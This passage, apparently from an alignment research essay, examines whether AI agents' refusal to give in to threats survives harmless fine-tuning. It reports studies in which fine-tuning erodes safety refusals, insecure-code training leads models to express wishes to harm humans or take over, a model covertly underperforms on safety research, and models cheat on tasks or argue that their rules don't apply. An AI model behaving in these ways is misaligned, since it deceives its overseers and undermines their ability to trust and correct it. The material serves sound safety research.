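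A power-hungry character is about as likely as a modest one to answer a medical question correctly, so even 6,000 correct answers would barely change the odds between the two. This is consistent with Kaplan's result on self-interest. Warm replies do distinguish between characters, because someone eager to comfort may be reluctant to contradict.

The account explains the loss of refusals less well. Someone who would help with malware and someone who would not could solve an algebra exercise in the same way, so the exercise gives no evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Yet training on maths can weaken refusals. The account could explain this if bare lists and worked solutions suggest a text with no careful assistant in it, but the more direct explanations in sections 3 to 5 seem likelier.

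Undesirable traits do not all change together. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be sycophantic raised measures of misalignment by less than 5 percentage points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* cites work in which agreement, flattery and truthfulness had separate internal directions. These results are compatible with the persona account, because many people are agreeable without being malicious. But some character would fit nearly any pattern, so the account is most informative when researchers use it to predict a change before they measure it.

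Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how complete it is.

### Emergent misalignment

The clearest evidence for the persona account is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad conduct in one narrow area leads to bad conduct in many others. In the original experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, models learned to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and some then expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. The training data were not harmless, so this is not an effect of benign fine-tuning.

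If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer causes broad misalignment. A conscientious character would also write the code when asked for it, so the ratio in the formula moves back towards 1. The difference is harder to explain as drift caused simply by learning to write the code.

The effect is often small. Kaplan cites Dickson's study of nine open models, in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07 to 0.68 per cent. Training on bad advice can have much larger effects. In Kaplan's main experiment, harmful answers replaced some of the correct ones in the set of 6,000 medical questions. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the models declined extra resources or powers, compared with the version trained only on correct answers.

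| Share of harmful answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | −5 | not tested |
| 50% | −1 | −15 | not tested |
| 75% | −1 | −30 | −19 |
| 90% | −9 | −36 | −27 |
| 100% | −12 | −43 | −31 |

Kaplan, like Giordani, sees emergent misalignment as an erosion of existing safety training rather than the learning of something new. But the erosion came from the harmful content of the training answers, not from fine-tuning alone, because fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions caused no comparable loss.

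The table also shows that a model can pass a test with reasoning on and fail badly with it off. A separate run limited Qwen to 256 tokens of reasoning, often cutting it off midway, and this still shrank the change at 75 per cent from 21 points to 5. The training examples contained no reasoning, so the new behaviour may be tied to answering directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect. In either case, researchers looking for changes in a disposition need to test both settings.

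Emergent misalignment can persist after training meant to remove it. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small model on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. Its misalignment score on unrelated image questions rose from about 1 to 71 out of 100, counting only the worst of three replies to each question. Further training on harmless answers reduced the misalignment substantially but did not eliminate it.

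### How long and how far trained behaviour carries

For threat refusal, it matters whether a good disposition can survive later training that is mostly about other things. The nearest evidence is in *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and varied what the training text said about AI. One version had extra synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. They then had each model choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios involving deception, power-seeking and similar risks.

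The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents did so 9 per cent of the time. The documents covered the same situations as these scenarios, but the rate also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on a second set that they did not cover. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, with rates of 31 per cent on the first set and 22 per cent on the second.

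All versions then went through the same post-training, which included about two million conversations. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. The gap narrowed from 36 to 25 points, so the effect of pretraining was weaker but still large.

The safety examples in that post-training mainly concerned misuse, such as toxic content, while the test scenarios mainly concerned an AI's own conduct. This makes the result a test of a rarely exercised disposition, but only a partial one, because the post-training also rewarded good behaviour in general, which may have helped to preserve the effect. Bad behaviour was less durable. A version pretrained on extra stories of misbehaving AI started at 51 per cent, yet did better than the ordinary model after post-training.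 The tests measured which of two written actions a model picked, and it may act differently as an agent.

How far training generalises seems to depend on what it teaches. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, although advising is a different task from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about well-behaved AI, also helped. Training on examples close to the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits.

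However, Lindsey (2026), a co-author of the persona post, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to refuse one kind of threat will refuse others, even before any later fine-tuning.

### A disposition that grew during training

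A model can also acquire a disposition that its developers did not intend and cannot trace. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the user.

This tendency grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The model tended to perform poorly when it had ethical doubts about the task, so it may have extended a reluctance it had learned elsewhere. The training may also have rewarded something closely related. Because the cause is unknown, this case can't count as drift under neutral training, but it does show that a disposition can grow without anyone aiming for it.

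The best evidence that dispositions can change without direct training concerns admitting ignorance and contradicting users. Nobody set out to weaken either, but the training data consistently favoured a competing habit, such as always answering or sounding warm. Emergent misalignment, the shift towards risk aversion and alignment pretraining show only that training on good or bad conduct can affect behaviour far outside the subject of the training. Where harmless data favoured neither the disposition nor a competing habit, as with medical advice and self-interest, researchers found little change in behaviour. However, these were mostly short LoRA runs, which could have missed a small change.

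## How far the findings on refusals carry over to threats

Developers train refusals on large numbers of examples, test them before release and retrain models that fail. Yet fine-tuning on a hundred everyday instructions is enough to remove most refusals in some models. Developers seem to do far less to shape how models respond to threats, and no standard test would detect a change. Harmless fine-tuning should therefore disrupt those responses at least as easily as it disrupts refusals.

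This is the best argument for treating the refusal studies as a warning about threats. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that refusals fell most for requests involving malware and fraud, which lends the argument some support if the reason is that safety training had covered those topics thinly.

The reply is that how much fine-tuning weakens a disposition depends on how hard the training pushes against it, as well as on how strong the disposition is. Refusal of harmful requests may therefore weaken more than refusal to give in to threats, even if it starts out stronger. Nearly every example in an instruction set rewards answering, which refusing always prevents. Wang and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning and the damaging kind of harmless fine-tuning both teach the model to answer where it used to refuse, but use different requests to do so. An algebra exercise doesn't reward giving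 in to an extortionist, so threat refusal might survive such training.

Refusals are also probably less well protected than the argument assumes. Guo and colleagues found that models trained on 256 extra safety examples lost more refusals to harmless training than models trained on no extra ones. The amount of training behind a disposition is therefore a poor guide to how well it survives later training.

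### Dispositions that later training does not oppose

If the reply is right, a value that conflicts with nothing in the later training data should survive that training. The closest test so far is *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals, a subject they chose partly because ordinary post-training covers it so little. A Gemini model then graded the trained model's answers to 26 questions about topics such as farming and wildlife management. For comparison, they trained a second model on questions paired with compassionate answers.

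| Training on compassion | Score before further training | After 2,500 ordinary instructions | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The first model's lead shrank from 36 points to half a point. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that this conflicts with earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning erases a behaviour only if the two are incompatible.

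But the second model's score rose by 11 points on data that had nothing to do with animals, so the score must partly depend on the style of the answers. The compassionate answers in its training data averaged only 74 tokens, while the first model had learned from long documents. Both may have ended near 52 per cent because they took on the style of the same instruction data. Some of the first model's drop would then reflect less thorough answers rather than less compassion. Part of the effect also survived instruction training. In a separate comparison, models trained on the animal documents still showed more compassion for humans after that training than models trained on documents about urban density.

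In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) also found that a preference faded under unrelated rewards. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and favouring American companies. Further reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for breaking one of the other rules, and this often eroded the preference for American companies too. The preference may have faded because the model was learning to disregard the whole constitution, and harmless data would be less likely to cause that.

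Other evidence supports the reply. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tuning on correct medical answers weakened refusals but barely changed how often the same models turned down extra resources or powers. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that post-training on coding may preserve values from earlier document training better than post-training on helpfulness does. If every change to the weights weakened values equally, the subject of the later training should matter less.

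On balance, the reply rebuts the claim that threat refusal should weaken more than refusals do. It doesn't show that threat refusal is safe, because the compassion scores fell steeply even though nothing in the data obviously opposed compassion. One difference between the two sets of results may be how the models acquired the dispositions. Kaplan's models were already reluctant to take extra power, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh had only just added compassion to theirs, using a few thousand documents.

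### What each explanation predicts for threats

Nobody has measured threat refusal before and after unrelated training, so the entries in this table are inferences from the accounts of lost refusals in sections 3 to 5 and the persona account in section 7.

| Account | Direction of change | Size | Variation between runs | Ease of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance pressure | Towards conceding, if the model treats a demand like a request | Large if it does, near zero if it doesn't | Small between seeds, large between datasets | Easy with examples of refusing threats, but later training can undo it |
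| Late, narrow step | Whichever way the training pushes | Large and sudden if the decision depends on such a step | Large close to the tipping point | Easy, with few examples |
| Undirected drift | Either way | Grows with the change in the weights | Large, with some runs moving in opposite directions | Easy if the change is small, once the developer knows which way it went |
| Persona | Towards what the character suggested by the data would do | Small for neutral answers, larger for meek or eager ones | Small between seeds, large between datasets | Hard with narrow examples, easier with material about the whole character |

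The entry for undirected drift depends on how the model came to refuse threats. Random changes to the weights can systematically weaken a behaviour if training has left it near a peak (Section 5). Training a model hard to refuse threats may create such a peak. If nobody trained the disposition, there is no reason to expect a peak, and drift could as easily strengthen the refusals as weaken them.

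An experiment could separate some of these accounts by fine-tuning one model on ten harmless datasets, with ten random seeds for each. If the concession rate varied as much between seeds as between datasets, undirected drift would be the most likely cause. If it varied mainly between datasets, the cause would more likely be compliance pressure or a change of persona. To distinguish those two, researchers could fine-tune the model on curt answers that do exactly what the user asks and, separately, on warm replies to people who have asked for nothing. The model should concede more after the curt answers if compliance pressure is the cause, and more after the warm replies if a change of persona is.

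The late step is harder to test from behaviour alone because it describes how a push takes effect rather than where it comes from. Researchers would have to repeat section 4's internal measurements on threats, first checking whether a model represents threats differently from ordinary offers.

### A demand from someone other than the user

A harmful request comes from the user, whose requests the model has learned to fulfil, whereas a threat usually comes from somebody else. In the scenarios by Oesterheld and colleagues, the prompt describes a threat and asks the model whether to give in. Either answer fulfils the user's request, so training a model to fulfil requests favours neither.

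That separation may not hold for agents. Software that connects two agents can put the other agent's messages where the user's would normally go, and a model trained to fulfil whatever appears there could also comply with a threat. A model may also follow a forceful instruction inside an email or a document. Researchers could test this by presenting the same threat in the user's position and inside a quoted message, before and after harmless fine-tuning. If compliance pressure contributes, fine-tuning should increase conceding more when the threat is in the user's position.

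Models don't yet treat outsiders consistently. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, a 2026 article from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a Claude model that runs a vending machine and might either give an overly generous deal to someone who asks nicely or drive an extremely hard bargain. The article attributes this inconsistency to how rarely models acting as agents have dealt with people other than their users, and it lists their response to blackmail among open questions. In practice, models may therefore distinguish users from outsiders too weakly to prevent training that makes them more compliant with users from also making them more likely to give in to threats.

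### Decisions that take many steps

A model that refuses a harmful request usually does so in its first few words, where safety training has most of its effect. An agent facing a threat has more to work out, such as how harmful it would be to comply and whether the threatener would follow through. Recent models do reason about such things. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play simulated nuclear crises and found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85 per cent of Claude's games, 71 per cent of Gemini's and 62 per cent of GPT-5.2's.

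Written reasoning should protect the final answer from a small change in which opening words the model favours. Once a model has written several paragraphs concluding that it shouldn't pay, it naturally continues with a refusal. In the experiments of section 4, even pretrained models without safety training mostly continued harmlessly when given an apology as the start of their response. Kaplan's results on harmful requests fit this, since Qwen lost far fewer refusals with reasoning on than with it off.

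Training can also change the reasoning, however. After the reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, Khursheed and colleagues read the reasoning their models wrote before giving such answers. In 92 per cent of cases, the models trained on a constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. Reminding the constitution-trained models of their rules did not bring the rate of harmful answers back down near its earlier level. An agent with a damaged policy on threats might likewise still state the policy but conclude that each new demand is a reasonable offer rather than a threat.

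A model can even state the right rule in its reasoning without the rule affecting its choice. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about a charter that sometimes rules out the cheapest ship, then trained them to choose ships for trading runs. In one experiment with reinforcement learning, the model often reasoned about ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the most profitable ship anyway. To find out whether an agent still refuses threats, a developer has to look at what it does when refusing has bad consequences.

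When an agent reasons at length before answering a threat, a change to its first words is therefore less likely to cause a sudden loss of its trained response than it is with harmful requests. Long reasoning protects less against a gradual change in how the agent weighs the arguments, and it can't help when the agent has to answer without reasoning.

### A mixed starting point

Refusal studies usually begin with a model that refuses almost every harmful request, but models differ much more in how often they give in to threats to begin with. Some models in the preliminary trials by Oesterheld and colleagues seemed never to concede, while others gave in even to pointless threats. In the scheduling test by Smith and colleagues, agents told to use coercion got their preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs. Another 44.7 per cent ended with no meeting, mostly when the other agent was Claude Sonnet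 4.6. Few runs ended in between, so an average over the three target models would describe none of them well.

A small change in the margin affects a disposition more when its rate is near the middle of the range. By the formula in section 3, a drop of 0.5 in the margin lowers a refusal rate of 99 per cent to 98.4 per cent, but lowers a rate of 50 per cent to 38 per cent. Training that barely affects refusals of harmful requests could therefore noticeably change how a model answers threats. An increase in the margin would also change the 50 per cent rate more, because that rate has more room to rise.

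Averages can hide such changes. A model might become firmer towards half of the threats and softer towards the rest, leaving its overall concession rate where it was. Researchers therefore need to compare answers scenario by scenario. Oesterheld and colleagues did this when they measured the effects of their methods, using the average of

(p_after − p_before)²

where p is the probability of conceding in one scenario. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical change of about 3 percentage points.

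Oesterheld and colleagues estimated each probability from 20 sampled answers, so two estimates can differ by chance alone. If the true probability stays at 0.5, the squared difference between two estimates still averages 0.025, which looks like a change of about 16 percentage points. They corrected for this noise, and a study of drift would have to do the same, or it would report drift in models that had not changed.

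### Deterrence can fail at a threshold

The harm from lost refusals grows roughly in proportion to how many are lost. If a model's harmful-compliance rate rises from 6 to 12 per cent and users keep making the same requests, it gives about twice as many harmful answers. This is a reasonable first estimate, though it is less exact when people deliberately look for harmful requests that the model will answer.

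Threats work differently, because the number of threats depends on how the target is likely to respond. In the example from section 6, a threatener gains on average only if the target concedes more than 25 per cent of the time. Suppose that ten potential threateners a year know the target's concession rate, make a threat only when they expect to gain, and always carry it out if the target refuses. The target loses 300 by conceding and 1,000 by refusing.

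| Concession rate | Threats a year | Average cost of each | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 30% | 10 | 790 | 7,900 |
| 60% | 10 | 580 | 5,800 |
| 100% | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |

A change from 10 to 20 per cent costs nothing, while a change from 20 to 30 per cent costs 7,900. Beyond the threshold, further weakening saves the target money because it suffers fewer punishments. The target loses most when it refuses often enough to suffer most of the damage but too rarely to deter threats. A modest loss of threat refusal can put a model in this position, so a fall that would be tolerable in refusals of harmful requests could be the most expensive one in refusals of threats.

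Real threateners don't know the concession rate exactly, which would smooth the jump, but they can choose the kind of threat that works best. Suppose an agent refuses every kind of threat with a margin of 2, so that it concedes to each 12 per cent of the time. Harmless training then shifts the margin for each kind by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The overall concession rate rises only to about 16 per cent, still well below the 25 per cent threshold. But the rate now exceeds that threshold for 18 per cent of the kinds of threat, and threateners who discover which kinds these are can profit from using them. Random drift would therefore be a problem for deterrence even if it strengthened as many responses as it weakened.

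Finding an agent's weak spots takes trial and error, and failed threats cost the threatener money. The search would be cheaper if many users deployed copies of the same model, because a threat that works on one copy should work on the others. Opponents can also learn from an agent's record. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2 earned a reputation for passivity, and its repeated de-escalation undermined its attempts to deter.

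A threatener that meets a firm target may also switch to another tactic, such as deception. In Smith and colleagues' three review settings, telling an agent to coerce the reviewer raised approvals by about 6 percentage points, while telling it to deceive the reviewer raised them by 31. An agent could keep refusing to give in to threats through years of fine-tuning and still give in to someone who lies about the facts.

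### When conceding is the right answer

Researchers can count a fall in refusals of clearly harmful requests as a loss. If a model concedes to more threats after fine-tuning, it is harder to judge whether it has lost a useful disposition or a harmful one, because conceding is the better policy when refusing deters too few threateners (section 6).

Refusals have a milder version of this problem, because models also refuse harmless requests. Researchers handle it by testing harmful and harmless requests separately, and they could do the same with pointless and real threats. Giving in to a pointless threat, such as one to bake pineapple pizzas, is always a mistake, so a change in that rate is easy to interpret. For real threats, test scenarios would need to specify whether the threatener can predict the agent's policy and how likely the threatener is to follow through. Training that made an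 agent concede more in all of these scenarios would be bad, but training that made it concede only where refusing deters nobody might be an improvement.

An unplanned change in how an agent responds to threats can do harm even when the new behaviour is as sensible as the old. If a firm has announced that its agent never pays, and fine-tuning makes the agent pay occasionally, a threatener who finds out has reason to doubt the whole policy. If a firm instead expects its agent to pay to end minor threats, and fine-tuning makes the agent refuse more often, the firm may suffer damage it never agreed to risk.

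### Three ways a model might come to refuse threats

Refusals of harmful requests also have the advantage that developers train them again in each round of post-training, whereas threat refusal may never have been trained at all. How well threat refusal is likely to hold up depends on whether a developer trained it directly, expected it to follow from general principles, or left it as a by-product of something else.

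**Trained in directly.** A developer could write threat scenarios with the desired answers and fine-tune on them. This is closest to how models learn to refuse harmful requests, so the refusal studies are most relevant here. Direct training can also generalize beyond its examples. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training on a cautious character made models risk-averse at other stakes and with resources other than money. Gemma models took on the character much more readily than Qwen models, though only after several million tokens of training with little effect. The same scenarios might therefore produce firm threat refusal in one model and very little in another.

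Some trained dispositions also last. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which training against scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, degraded only slightly under further reinforcement learning on capabilities. But training that directly opposes a disposition can overcome it. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers of a certain kind, their models with a constitution gave such answers to 60 per cent of test requests halfway through training, compared with 82 per cent for the original model. By the end, the rates were about equal. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so the delay did not come from that rule.

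Harmless fine-tuning data rarely reward giving in to threats, so they would probably push against directly trained threat refusal much less than they push against refusal of harmful requests. A developer who has the threat scenarios can also mix some of them into later training, as Oesterheld and colleagues did to keep answers to real threats steady. Few firms that fine-tune the finished model would have those scenarios.

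A developer might instead teach a model a general principle, such as why giving in to threats is a bad policy or why to act with integrity under pressure, and expect the model to apply it to threats. The ship experiments by Baines and colleagues suggest that this works weakly for cases the model has never practised. The researchers gave models documents about a charter with seven clauses, then trained them on decisions that illustrated five. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the other two clauses 53 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent without the charter documents. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the rate rose only from 26 to 37 per cent. Removing worked examples of the two clauses from the documents reduced the benefit further. Teaching a principle against conceding may therefore have limited effect unless the training also shows a model refusing to give in to threats.

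A small amount of contrary training data also greatly weakened principles learned this way. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after training on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When 2 per cent of those decisions favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 per cent. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but it began to follow the charter less often as doing so became more expensive. A model with a similarly weakened principle might refuse small demands backed by small threats but give in when the threatened damage is large.

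A reversal that large may not carry over to harmless fine-tuning, because the contrary decisions concerned the same choice that the test measured, whereas recipes and algebra contain no examples of giving in to extortion. A closer parallel would be customer-service conversations in which the assistant sometimes placates an angry customer who threatens a bad review. A developer would probably call such data harmless, but even a few of these conversations could teach a model to give in to threats.

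Later training can weaken a principle's influence without contradicting it. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on stories of misbehaving AI made a model similar to o4-mini less aligned in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. If good principles fade in the same way, training on documents alone won't be enough to make them last. Tice and colleagues also found that models pretrained on stories of well-behaved AI still became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice, like the other versions tested.

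Teaching the principle and demonstrating the behaviour together works better than either alone. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that the combination lowered the rate of misaligned conduct from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. With a strong alternative, training on demonstrations that included reasoning about the rules, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent. A developer who wanted threat refusal to last would probably do best to explain the policy in documents and train on threat scenarios.

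In many current models, threat refusal is probably a by-product of some other trait. Sonnet's firmness in the tests by Smith and colleagues, for example, could come from a general habit of following written policy or from a tendency to hold out for compromise. Its threat refusal would then weaken or strengthen along with that trait. Training a model to be warm and accommodating might weaken the refusal, even if no training example mentions a threat, while training it to apply rules strictly might strengthen it.

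The link may not be visible before fine-tuning. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that ordinary training on documents can tie two behaviours together, and that the tied behaviour can remain largely unexpressed until later training brings it out. A model might pass a test on threats, then begin to concede after fine-tuning on a behaviour that earlier training happened to link with conceding. The reply at the start of this section is weakest here, because harmless data can easily oppose the trait that threat refusal depends on, even if they may not oppose the refusal itself.

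### From one model generation to the next

Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model. When a developer pretrains a successor from scratch, neither those weights nor any drift in them carries over. A disposition can then persist only through the data, the developer's written policies and people's expectations.

Forethought's article on stickiness argues that early behaviour could persist through all of these changes. Developers train new models partly on answers and reasoning written by old ones, which can pass on more than the intended skill. In one experiment the article describes, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then kept only the reasoning from attempts where it hadn't cheated. A second model trained on that reasoning still became more inclined to cheat. Companies are also slow to rewrite policies that many departments have agreed on, and customers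 build software that relies on a model behaving as before.

Most of these forces would currently do little to support threat refusal. Old models' solutions to maths and coding problems may carry the models' general character, but they contain few threats. Customers can only come to rely on behaviour they have seen. The article compares dealings with outsiders to wet cement, because the first habits could be hard to change later. Once agents routinely negotiate with each other, everyone could come to plan around their early responses to blackmail.

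The opposing view is that competition will undo whatever character developers choose today. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* describes this view and then argues against it. Companies have to satisfy customers, governments and the public, and users can instruct or fine-tune a model to behave as they like. A threat policy could come under this pressure because the losses it causes are easier to see than the threats it deters. A customer will complain if their agent refuses a demand for 300 and they suffer 1,000 in damage, but they won't know about a threat that was never made because of the policy.

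The article replies that competition leaves developers considerable freedom, especially over rare situations. For example, markets won't directly shape how a model behaves in a constitutional crisis, because such crises hardly ever happen. It adds that early choices can influence what the public later demands. Both points apply to threats against AI agents while these remain uncommon. But if the market doesn't push developers to remove a model's refusal to give in to threats, it also doesn't push them to keep it. Customers wouldn't notice the refusal weakening, so a developer could lose it between one model and the next without losing sales.

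Whether threat refusal persists across model generations therefore depends mainly on whether the developer deliberately aims for it. A developer with a written policy, training scenarios and a test can train it into each new model, whatever happened to the last one. If it arose as a by-product, each successor may or may not acquire it, depending on thousands of unrelated choices about data. A developer who never measured it in the old model would have no way of telling that the new one lacked it.
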